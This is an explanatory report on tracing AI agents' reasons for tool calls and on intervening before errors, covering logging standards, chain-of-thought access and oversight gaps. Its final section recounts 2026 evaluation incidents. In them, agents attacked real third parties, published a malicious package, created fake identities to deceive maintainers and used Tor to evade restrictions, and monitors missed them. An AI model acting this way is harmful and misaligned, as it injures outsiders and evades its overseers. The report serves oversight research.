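# Tracing an AI agent's reasons for its tool calls and sub-goals, and stepping in before an error

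## What an agent does in a run, and what it takes to step in before an error

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the task ends. Each action is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function such as a database query or an account lock. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how the AI company's customers use its models. Software engineering made up nearly half of the almost one million tool calls in the study, while customer service, sales and finance each made up a few per cent at most. Some agents now work for hours without a person involved.

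The people responsible for an agent judge its steps from the trace, the time-ordered record of one run. A trace may contain the agent's stated reason for a step, which can differ from the step's actual cause. Intervention means that a person or program stops, changes or redirects the run before a step takes effect. The opportunities to intervene depend on how the agent's loop works.

### The agent loop

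The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and writes the trace. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The harness assembles an input: standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on file permissions and when to ask the user before running a command, the current folder, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call. In Bolin's example, it writes some reasoning and then calls a function named "shell" with a command that prints a file. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the command's output to the previous input, and sends the whole list back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of calls.

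A tool call is only text until the harness executes it, so a person or a program can step in before then. Each new input to the model begins with an exact copy of the previous one, followed by new text, at least until the history exceeds the model's limit and the harness replaces it with a shorter version. So whatever the agent concluded at step 2 is normally still part of its input at step 20.

During a run, the agent adopts sub-goals, intermediate aims that serve the task. It may or may not write them down. The definition of Codex's built-in planning tool requires a plan but leaves the explanation optional. In their review of the field, *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe the way agents break up and rank goals as largely unobservable.

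Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, give a compact notation for the trace up to step t. Slightly simplified, it is

τₜ = (o₀, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₜ, aₜ, oₜ))

Here o₀ is the initial observation, aᵢ the action at step i, oᵢ the observation that comes back (a tool's response, say, or a screenshot), and rᵢ the agent's recorded reasoning "if available". The qualification matters, because some harnesses store no reasoning and some model providers release only a summary of it. The agent then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the task goal g and the trace so far:

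aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | g, τₜ)

The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, its overall way of choosing actions. Because the next action is sampled, the same trace can lead to a different action each time.

### An invented example: the locked account

In this invented example, a hospital's security agent receives an alert about a pharmacist's account and an instruction to deal with the suspicious login. The initial observation o₀ is the alert, which records a sign-in at 14:02 from an unfamiliar address.

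| Step | Recorded reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check where this user normally signs in. | Fetch sign-in history | 07:55 from a hospital workstation, 14:02 from the unfamiliar address |
| 2 | Two places on one day suggests a stolen password. Contain the account. | Save a plan: contain the account, then report | Plan saved |
| 3 | (none recorded) | Look up the user in the staff directory | Pharmacist, inpatient dispensary, on shift until 20:00 |
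| 4 | See who else uses this address. | Search today's sign-ins | Eleven other employees, all through the new remote-access service |
| 5 | Find a way to contain the account. | List the response functions | End one session; demand a fresh sign-in; lock the account |
| 6 | A lock contains the account fully. | Lock the account | Lock succeeded at 14:09 |

The pharmacist can no longer open the dispensing system, and orders for the wards begin to wait.

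Taken alone, the call at step 6 looks reasonable. It names the right account, its arguments are valid, and it carries out the plan. Locking an account is also a routine response to a stolen password. Microsoft's security software can disable a user account automatically, and the company's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how an analyst can re-enable it. The agent made the damaging choice four steps earlier, when it adopted "contain the account" as its sub-goal. From then on it looked for ways to contain the account and no longer asked whether the account needed containing. The observation at step 4 pointed to an innocent explanation, but the agent did not follow it up.

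Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and found that the error that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, the trace contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs and nobody checked its agreement with human annotators, so the exact shares are provisional. The paper also describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to get a file location from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and sent its question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, and nobody restored the account's original name.

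### Three questions about a step

A person who opens the trace can see from the actions and observations that the agent locked the account at 14:09, and with what arguments. In the recorded reasoning, which may be incomplete, the agent gave as its reason that two sign-ins from different places suggested a stolen password.

It is harder to establish what caused the choice. The two sign-ins may have caused it, or the alert may have carried a "high severity" label and the agent would have locked any account under that label, in which case its remark about the two places played no part in the decision. The trace would contain the same text either way. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator could remove the label, re-run the model many times from step 1, a method called resampling, and count how often it still set out to contain the account.

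The cause of an agent's action can also differ from its justification. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the records that agents leave, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. A reviewer who finds good evidence for a step in the trace knows that the step was defensible, but not whether the agent took it because of that evidence.

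People and models that read a transcript usually fail even to find where the run went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from successive points in 47 of its own failed runs, 331 times per run on average. The share of restarts that succeeded estimates V(hₜ), the probability that the agent completes the task from step t with its remaining budget. The decisive step is the one with the largest fall in V. Four leading language models then read the same transcripts and named the first mistake in each. Only seven of their 188 answers picked the decisive step, and V had not fallen at two thirds of the steps they picked. V had also not fallen at five of the ten tested steps that a human annotator picked. V shows where the agent lost the task, not why it acted as it did, but these results are a reason to distrust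 a plausible reading of a transcript.

Readers also tend to look too late in the run. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents an automatic diagnosis tool for coding agents and reports that when the tool misplaced the decisive error, 81% of its guesses came after the true step, and the average delay was 14.5 steps. One cause was a flawed early plan that had not yet shown up in any code. The sub-goal at step 2 of the invented case is this kind of error.

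### Four conditions for stepping in

To step in on the strength of an agent's reasons, the people responsible for it need four things:

1. The trace contains a reason for the step.
2. The reason is the real one, meaning that it reflects what drove the choice.
3. Someone reads and understands the reason before the step takes effect.
4. That person can stop or change the step.

Each condition can fail on its own. A security analyst might read the plan at step 2, see the flaw immediately, and have no way to halt the run before 14:09. Or the harness might pause before the lock but show the analyst only the call, which looks fine. If the stated reason isn't why the agent chose the step, a careful analyst who can halt the run can still approve the wrong step.

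Some errors can be prevented without knowing the agent's reasons. A rule in the harness that refuses to lock any clinician's account during a shift would have prevented the pharmacist's lockout, whatever the agent was thinking. Such rules take little effort to add and are worth having, but somebody has to foresee each case, and this rule would also keep the account open to a thief who had stolen a pharmacist's password. Telling a false alarm from a real theft requires looking at why the agent believes the password is stolen.

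Earlier work on human oversight divides the requirements differently. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relays a test with four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk), self-control (for instance, not being exhausted) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). In this report, self-control and fitting intentions fall under reading and understanding. Epistemic access needs to be split for agents, because the explanation comes from the system under review and may not be true. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the overseer's capacity to act, including authority and skill, from whether an intervention is available and viable at that moment.

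*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines what it means to intervene "in time" by marking three points in an unsafe run: the signal s, the first step at which the risk is visible; the boundary b, the step that breaks the policy; and the last preventable step h, the last step at which intervening can still avert the harm, with s ≤ b ≤ h. Its scheme for training a monitor favours a clarifying question between s and b, and at h accepts only a stop. In the invented run, the signal comes at step 3 at the latest, when the plan already reads "contain the account" and the directory shows a pharmacist in the middle of a shift. The boundary is step 6, so an analyst has three steps in which to act, and at machine speed those may last seconds.

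Measured windows for stepping in are also short. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, with human annotators settling every label. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point after which the annotators saw no recovery, and about 16 for the first visible sign of trouble. Within a single run, the first two were typically one step apart, a narrower gap than the medians suggest. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may leave a longer or shorter window.

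However, stepping in at every error would be wasteful, because agents often correct their own mistakes in later steps, which is known as self-recovery. Duan and colleagues found that agents operating desktop programs and websites recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors this way. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. A person watching a run therefore has to judge both whether a step is wrong and whether the agent is about to correct it. Many runs offer no obvious moment for that judgement. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as producing streams of small, low-stakes actions whose effects add up, and says that reviewing them continuously would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

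Public descriptions of agent systems cover records of what agents do much more often than opportunities to act on those records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) audited 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6, and means of recovery in 2. The audit covers only what developers and researchers published, so some systems may have controls that nobody has described.

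### Reversible and irreversible steps

How late a person can step in depends on whether the agent's action can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides the state of a run into the agent's context, which is the text it has accumulated, and the state of the outside world. The harness can always return the context to an earlier point by cutting off the end. Changes to the outside world are only partly reversible. Some actions, such as reading a log, change nothing, and others have an inverse that restores the earlier state. The rest have no remedy, or none that is practical.

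Rewinding the context is the easy part, but it often doesn't help. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error. If the hospital's harness rewound its agent to step 5, the plan would still be to "contain the account".

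*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of tool call, based on how far their effects on the outside world can be undone. They range from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, which includes any intended delivery of content to outsiders. People who read a message may still know what it said after it is deleted. Under this scheme, exact restoration requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that whoever acts already has the power to write that state back without another person's help, and that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

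The account lock may fail two of the requirements for reversibility, although it looks reversible because it is one setting with two values. If only the help desk can unlock accounts, the agent cannot undo its own step. And once a nurse has gone without a drug because the pharmacist could not release it, somebody has acted on the changed state. Unlocking the account restores the setting but does not undo the late dose. Undoing a step can also cause harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy erased work that someone else had added after it was saved.

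Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample of agents in use were irreversible and that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Its Claude model classified each call separately, without the rest of the run as context, so it would probably count a call that locks an account as reversible, even in a hospital.

With a reversible step, the last preventable moment h can fall after the boundary b. If an analyst notices the lock at 14:10 and the next urgent order arrives at 14:20, unlocking the account still prevents the harm. With an irreversible step, such as an email to a patient, b and h coincide, so the reading and understanding must be finished before the harness executes the call. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request for approval that comes after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". The list of functions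 at step 5 gave the hospital's agent milder options than the lock, such as closing the session or requiring a new sign-in. The pharmacist could have recovered from either within a minute without help, so a harness could let those calls run and hold only the lock for a person to decide.

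## What agent logs record and leave out

Whether a trace contains an agent's reason for a step depends on the log format, the operator's settings and how much of the model's reasoning the provider releases. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software runs, publishes a common format that includes fields for generative AI. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, several coding agents can export records in this format. Copilot in the VS Code editor produces full traces. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code export log events and metrics, and Claude Code's support for traces is still in beta.

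OpenTelemetry's format for AI logs is unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI fields to a separate repository in June 2026, labels them "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. The old reference page, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, now marks the current fields as moved. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model provider. Tools built on version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep the old names by default, so two agents' logs from the same week can use different names for the same field.

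### The locked account as a tracing tool stores it

An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, and it can have a parent span. For an agent, the parent is usually the whole run, and its children are the model calls ("chat") and the tool executions ("execute_tool"). The run that locked the pharmacist's account would look roughly like this, with invented tool names and times:

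```
invoke_agent account_response        14:08:30   38.0 s
├── chat                             14:08:30    4.0 s
├── execute_tool get_signin_history  14:08:34    1.0 s
├── chat                             14:08:35    7.0 s
├── execute_tool save_plan           14:08:42    0.1 s
├── chat                             14:08:42    2.9 s
├── execute_tool find_employee       14:08:45    1.0 s
├── chat                             14:08:46    4.0 s
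├── execute_tool search_signins      14:08:50    3.0 s
├── chat                             14:08:53    4.0 s
├── execute_tool list_responses      14:08:57    1.0 s
├── chat                             14:08:58    5.0 s
├── execute_tool lock_account        14:09:03    1.0 s
└── chat                             14:09:04    4.0 s
```

Each span also carries fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every field a requirement level. Tracing tools always fill in the Required fields, fill in the Conditionally Required ones in stated circumstances, and normally fill in the Recommended ones. Opt-In fields stay empty unless the operator switches them on. The main fields for step 6, at the levels set in version 1.40, are these:

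| Span | Field | Value in the example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Start, end and parent | 14:08:58 to 14:09:03, under `invoke_agent` | Part of the span itself |
| Model call | `gen_ai.operation.name` | chat | Required |
| Model call | `gen_ai.request.model` | the model's name | Conditionally Required |
| Model call | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 5,210 | Recommended |
| Model call | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | tool_calls | Recommended |
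| Model call | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | the hospital's standing instructions | **Opt-In** |
| Model call | `gen_ai.input.messages` | the alert and everything since | **Opt-In** |
| Model call | `gen_ai.output.messages` | "A lock contains the account fully", then the call | **Opt-In** |
| Model call | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | the tools the agent could use | **Opt-In** |
| Tool execution | Start, end and parent | 14:09:03 to 14:09:04, under `invoke_agent` | Part of the span itself |
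| Tool execution | `gen_ai.operation.name` | execute_tool | Required |
| Tool execution | `gen_ai.tool.name` | lock_account | Recommended |
| Tool execution | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | an identifier for this call | Recommended |
| Tool execution | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | the pharmacist's user name | **Opt-In** |
| Tool execution | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | locked | **Opt-In** |

With the default settings, the agent's log shows that it locked an account but not whose. The hospital's login system probably has its own record of that. The sub-goal is harder to recover from elsewhere. The agent wrote "contain the account" in the arguments of the planning tool at step 2, and the default log records the tool's name but not those arguments.

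OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* shows the same gap in a harmless case. A user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model calls a weather function. The log shows that the function ran, but it includes the city and the forecast, which appear in the messages sent to and from the model, only when content recording is on. Another example stores a model's reasoning as a labelled part of the output message, directly before the answer. An operator who turns recording on could therefore have the agent's reason for the lock next to the lock in the log, if the model's provider returns the reasoning.

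OpenTelemetry leaves the content out by default because it is often sensitive and large. Storage is expensive, regulations may restrict what an operator can keep, and engineers who need the timings may have no reason to read the text. In the hospital's case, the text includes an employee's role and shift. OpenTelemetry suggests recording the content directly in the spans mainly in test environments. For systems in use, where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access rules, and putting a reference to it in the span. This suits a hospital because a small group of investigators could read the reasoning while everyone else saw only the timings. But the version 1.40 document still lists a common format for these references as future work, so one company's viewer may not find text that another company's tool has stored. Tracing tools may also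 shorten or filter the messages to save space, which could remove the sentence an investigator needs.

### What the fields do not cover

If an operator turns on every optional field, the log records most of what the model received, with separate fields for the standing instructions, the message history and the tool definitions. OpenTelemetry advises against recording the tool definitions by default because they are large. Without them, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the hospital's agent could have consulted the help desk before it locked the account.

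No field records the options that the agent rejected. At step 5 the agent received a list of three possible responses, so a full log would show that ending the session and demanding a fresh sign-in were available. Only the model's recorded reasoning could show whether it weighed them. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of alternative answers requested from the model, and the log can hold all of those answers. But they are separate complete outputs, not options the model considered while producing a single output.

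There is also no field for the sub-goal an agent is pursuing at a given step. Krishnachaitanyakc (2026), in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, a proposal submitted to OpenTelemetry in April, explains that engineers want to see planning separately so they can tell why an agent gave a wrong answer. The plan may have been bad, in which case the agent needs new instructions, or a tool may have returned stale data and need repair. In the proposal's example, an agent runs for 1,200 milliseconds and spends the first 400 on a model call that could be planning, reasoning or a direct attempt at an answer. The proposal places such a call under a parent span named "plan", so that engineers can find and time it. By August, Boyu Wang had listed "plan" among the format's agent operations.

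In the hospital's log, a plan span would mark the model call at step 2 as planning. But the proposal adds no field for the plan's strategy or number of steps, so the plan itself would still be in the optional content. Under the proposal, tracing tools should emit the span only where the agent's software has an explicit planning stage, which excludes sub-goals that a model adopts outside such a stage. The span for step 6 also wouldn't show that the agent was still following the plan from step 2.

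The format records more about the agent's identity, with fields for its name, identifier and version. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that these fields help a developer trace a failure to a particular build, but an auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent to act, under what constraints, and whether the constraints held. The hospital's log would identify the agent that locked the account, but it has no standard field for the person who allowed the agent to lock accounts.

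A log also has no field that connects a value in a tool call's arguments to the document it came from. It can list the documents that a search returned, with a relevance score for each, and the arguments of the next tool call. But if an agent prescribes a dose or pays an invoice, a reader has to guess which of several documents supplied the number.

### Provenance tracing

Provenance tracing means recording those links. The survey by Wang and colleagues on the records that agents leave represents a run as a graph. Each node is either a piece of content, such as an alert or an argument value, or an event, such as a tool call. The connections between nodes are of nine kinds, shown here with examples from the locked account:

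| Relation | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use: an event takes in content | The model call at step 6 received the alert | Read the harness's log |
| Generate: an event produces content | The directory lookup produced the pharmacist's entry | Read the harness's log |
| Update: a new version replaces an old one | A revised plan would replace the saved one | Read the log if the storage keeps versions, otherwise judge |
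| Derive: content comes from transforming other content | The user name in the lock call comes from the alert | Compare the two contents |
| Trigger: something causes a step to happen | The alert started the run | Read the log if the harness starts the step automatically, otherwise re-run |
| Depend-on: something shapes a step's arguments or behaviour | The plan at step 2 shaped the choice of a lock | Re-run with the item changed or removed, or track the flow of data |
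| Support: content justifies a claim or action | Two distant sign-ins are some evidence of theft | Judge the contents |
| Contradict: two contents conflict | Eleven colleagues at the same address conflict with the theory of a lone thief | Judge the contents |
| Invalidate: a later, authoritative item makes an earlier one unusable | A notice from the IT department that the address is the hospital's own | Judge the contents, their authority and their dates |

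Some relations are much easier to establish than others. The harness can log every Use link automatically, but these links are not very informative, since the model call at step 6 has one to nearly everything before it. A Depend-on link would show the investigator what drove the choice, but logs never record one directly. The order of events doesn't establish one either, which is why the survey handles sequence with timestamps and doesn't treat it as a relation.

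Wang and colleagues therefore recommend marking each link with its origin. A link is "instrumented" if the harness logged it, "inferred" if a person or a model worked it out afterwards, and "declared" if the agent reported it. They consider declared links the weakest, since a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. The recorded reasoning at step 6 gives a declared link between the lock and the aim of containing the account, so the investigator would still have to test it by re-running the step.

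Tracing can also cover individual arguments in a tool call, and the survey says high-impact tool use may require this during the run. For instance, a harness that tracked the source of each argument could block a payment to a bank account whose number came from an unknown sender's email. Such tracking would not have helped the pharmacist, because the user name in the lock call was correct and came from a genuine alert.

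The reliability of a provenance record also depends on whoever holds it, since they may be able to alter it. The survey compared descriptions of tracing systems and found no mention of signatures or other protection against later changes to the record. It covers 71 works, chosen by following citations from 15 starting points, so other systems may have such protection. Seventeen of the 71 are preprints, concentrated in monitoring and run-time control. Protection against changes matters most after an accident, when the company that produced the log may itself be under investigation.

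### How much of the chain of thought providers return

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before acting, is the most likely place to find a rejected option or a sub-goal that isn't stated elsewhere. But an agent's operator can store only what the model's provider returns, which may be the full text, a summary, an encrypted block or nothing.

OpenAI's models illustrate all four. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the internal reasoning that its models produce before a response, which helps them plan and use tools. OpenAI does not release this text for the models it hosts. A developer can request a summary and can also get the reasoning in encrypted form, which the harness sends back to the model on later turns. The hospital could keep the encrypted reasoning for years but could not read it. Summaries are also available for newer models, and the cloud company Vercel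 documents the option beside an example call to GPT-6 Astra. The full text is available for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of downloadable models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return it to users, and adds that the hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

A model may return no reasoning summary even when the request asks for one. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, includes a July 2025 response in which o3 called a function after an empty summary. A later reply, written on behalf of OpenAI, called this expected behaviour under some conditions, "particularly when tools is included". Leaving the tools out of the request tended to produce summaries more reliably, but an agent cannot work without tools. The reply also announced an improved process for the GPT-5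 models, so the problem may no longer occur. Still, an empty reasoning field, like the one at step 3 of the locked-account run, doesn't show that the model acted without reasoning.

OpenAI says in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it shows only summaries of its models' reasoning for safety reasons. An operator investigating an agent therefore cannot see the original reasoning or check what the summary left out.

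LiteLLM, software that gives many companies' models a common interface, puts the models' reasoning in a field with the same name for every provider. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* lists DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral and OpenAI among the supported sources. Anthropic's models also return a "thinking" block, which holds readable text and a signature. OpenAI's hosted models supply only summaries, so the common field can contain a summary in one logged run and something fuller in the next, and neither its name nor its format shows which. An operator comparing agents would have to record the difference separately.

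If the model returns no readable reasoning, the log may still show how long the reasoning was. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) used for reasoning. The hospital might learn that its agent reasoned at length before the lock and barely at all before the directory lookup, but not what it considered.

Operators partly decide how long to keep these records, though a law may set a minimum. OpenTelemetry sets no storage period, and Boyu Wang advises operators to decide, before they turn on recording, how long to keep content, where to send it and who may read it. Reasoning can be removed from the model's own input much sooner. With o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI discards the reasoning after each turn and carries forward only the inputs and outputs. For gpt-oss, it advises developers to keep the reasoning while tool calls continue and to drop it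 after the model's next final message.

Suppose an analyst asks the hospital's agent at 14:15 why it locked the account. If the harness has dropped the earlier reasoning, the model has to compose a new explanation from its tool calls and their results. The explanation may be sensible, but the model produces it without recalling its original reasoning. To read that reasoning, the analyst needs a copy that the harness saved during the run.

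### What deployed agents show their users

The formats and options above describe what an agent's developer could record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) covers what developers disclose about 30 agents in use. Searches with a language model produced 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals through several tool calls, change things in its environment and handle a variety of tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. It needed some sign of importance too, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer worth at least a billion dollars. The final list has 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business tasks.

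Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. Each handled particular fields for every agent to keep the judgements consistent, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. They discussed and settled 37 discrepancies among the 1,350 entries. They did not test the agents' behaviour.

Of the Index's 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) had no public information, compared with 17% of entries across the whole Index. The share was highest for business platforms (66%) and lowest for chat applications (44%). Only Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields. These figures describe safety disclosure in general, including guardrails, outside testing and known incidents. The Index covers traces separately, under autonomy and control.

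Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provide detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning. Another 6 show summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool calls. Twelve offer no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. For many of the business platforms, they could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. This gap is serious because some of these platforms start agents automatically when an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody watching.

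Even the 10 agents with visible reasoning may not show all of it. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the policies of three companies largely determine what reasoning an agent can show. An agent built on OpenAI's hosted models can display a summary at most. Nine of the agents let the customer choose between providers, and a customer who changes the model may unintentionally change what the trace contains.

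The Index also reports that 20 of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four run autonomously with no documented way to do either. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A hospital using such a platform could see one agent about to lock the wrong account and have to switch off all its other agents as well to prevent it.

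These counts rest on public information. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and the developers of just 4 of the 30 agents sent substantive comments. A business platform marked "None found" may well have logs that are documented only for paying customers. The Index covers agents as they were at the end of 2025, and its criteria exclude agents built for a single field, such as the hospital's, which only handles security alerts.

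## The 2026 security-test intrusions: reasons written down and read too late

A full record of an agent's reasoning helps only if somebody reads it in time. In 2026, agents in two organisations' security tests attacked real companies and people, and the traces contain the plans and doubts the agents wrote down as they worked. The organisations were Anthropic, which can read its own models' full chain of thought, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests the most capable models.

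Both were running hacking exercises. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, the tester hides secret information on a machine in a made-up network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Testers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the model can do.

### Seven runs at Anthropic

Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises in which Anthropic's incidents took place. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. In an analysis published in September, Anthropic counted seven runs in four incidents, the earliest in January. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

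Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. While trying to register there, it wrote that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". It next wrote that publishing on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided that the internet around it was probably simulated. It eventually published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

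An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a sealed copy. It then broke into a neighbouring system belonging to an uninvolved company. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

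Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. It wrote that it had reached a real website with real users, but carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it with a command, which failed because of a fault in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times. In between, it broke into a third party's machine, and in three places it wrote that the systems it had found might be unrelated to the exercise.

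For the other three incidents, Anthropic's numbering of the actions shows how long a reader would have had between a telling remark and the harm:

| Model | Remark in the reasoning | Harmful step | Actions in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Action 81: the registration page seems to be on the real internet | Publishes the package, from about action 1395 | About 1,300 |
| Research model | Action 628: ends its tests and concludes that the internet is a copy | Breaks into a neighbouring system, from action 772 | About 140 |
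| Claude Opus 4.7 (the run Anthropic studied most closely) | Action 1820: the target is a real website | Downloads all users' email addresses, from action 1841 | About 20 |

If Mythos 5 worked at an even pace, 1,300 actions took about seven hours, even if this was the shortest run. The same calculation gives between 6 and 20 minutes for Opus 4.7. Both times are much longer than the few seconds in the invented hospital case, and someone reading along could have ended either run.

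That person would have needed to interpret the remarks correctly, though. Everyone at Anthropic and Irregular thought the exercises were offline, so a reader might well have agreed with Mythos 5 that it was looking at a simulation. The remark at action 81 was useful mainly as a reason to check the connection. It was also easy to miss. Anthropic found only three places in the 1,881 actions of the Mythos 5 run where the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet. The failed attempts to quit in the January run were easier to understand, since an agent that repeatedly tries to end its task needs attention whatever it believes about the internet.

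Anthropic's first public account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), relied on the models' written remarks and attributed most of the behaviour to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. In September, after experiments had cast doubt on whether those remarks were sincere, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims from them.

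### How Anthropic searched its transcripts

Anthropic's own monitoring did not catch the intrusions. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began to review its own transcripts for similar incidents, and it stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three of the four incidents. It notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

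The review covered 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look and what to open next. Anthropic says it chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. An agent searching this way may not look everywhere, and the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the January run. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while it was collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate.

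It then searched far more widely, through roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and logs of agents that worked for other agents. The search had two stages:

1. A scan of all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%.
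2. A review by Claude of each of the 9.2 million.

The first-stage scan looks for evidence that appears in a transcript regardless of what the model believed. For example, the record of the Mythos 5 run contains a real server's address even where the model's reasoning describes that server as simulated. A scan can also cover every transcript, whereas an agentic search covers only those the agent opens.

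The second stage is more fragile because a language model reads the transcripts, and the reasoning in them can sway it. This happened when Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 run. The two-stage search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but a search could pass this check and still miss kinds of incidents that nobody has seen yet.

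### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

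In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented online identities to vouch for it. The trace includes its reasoning about the deception. Willison (2026), a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison that reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report, includes a summarised passage in which the agent plans to delay a supportive comment from its second account "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The comment was a reply to a member of the public who had already warned that the code contained malware, so at least one person had recognised the attack while the agent was still working.

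On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert that data was leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

General security monitoring raised the alarm, and staff then learned from the trace what the unusual traffic was for. The agent triggered the alert only because it had used Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. It probably would not have done so if it had posted the same code over an ordinary connection. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

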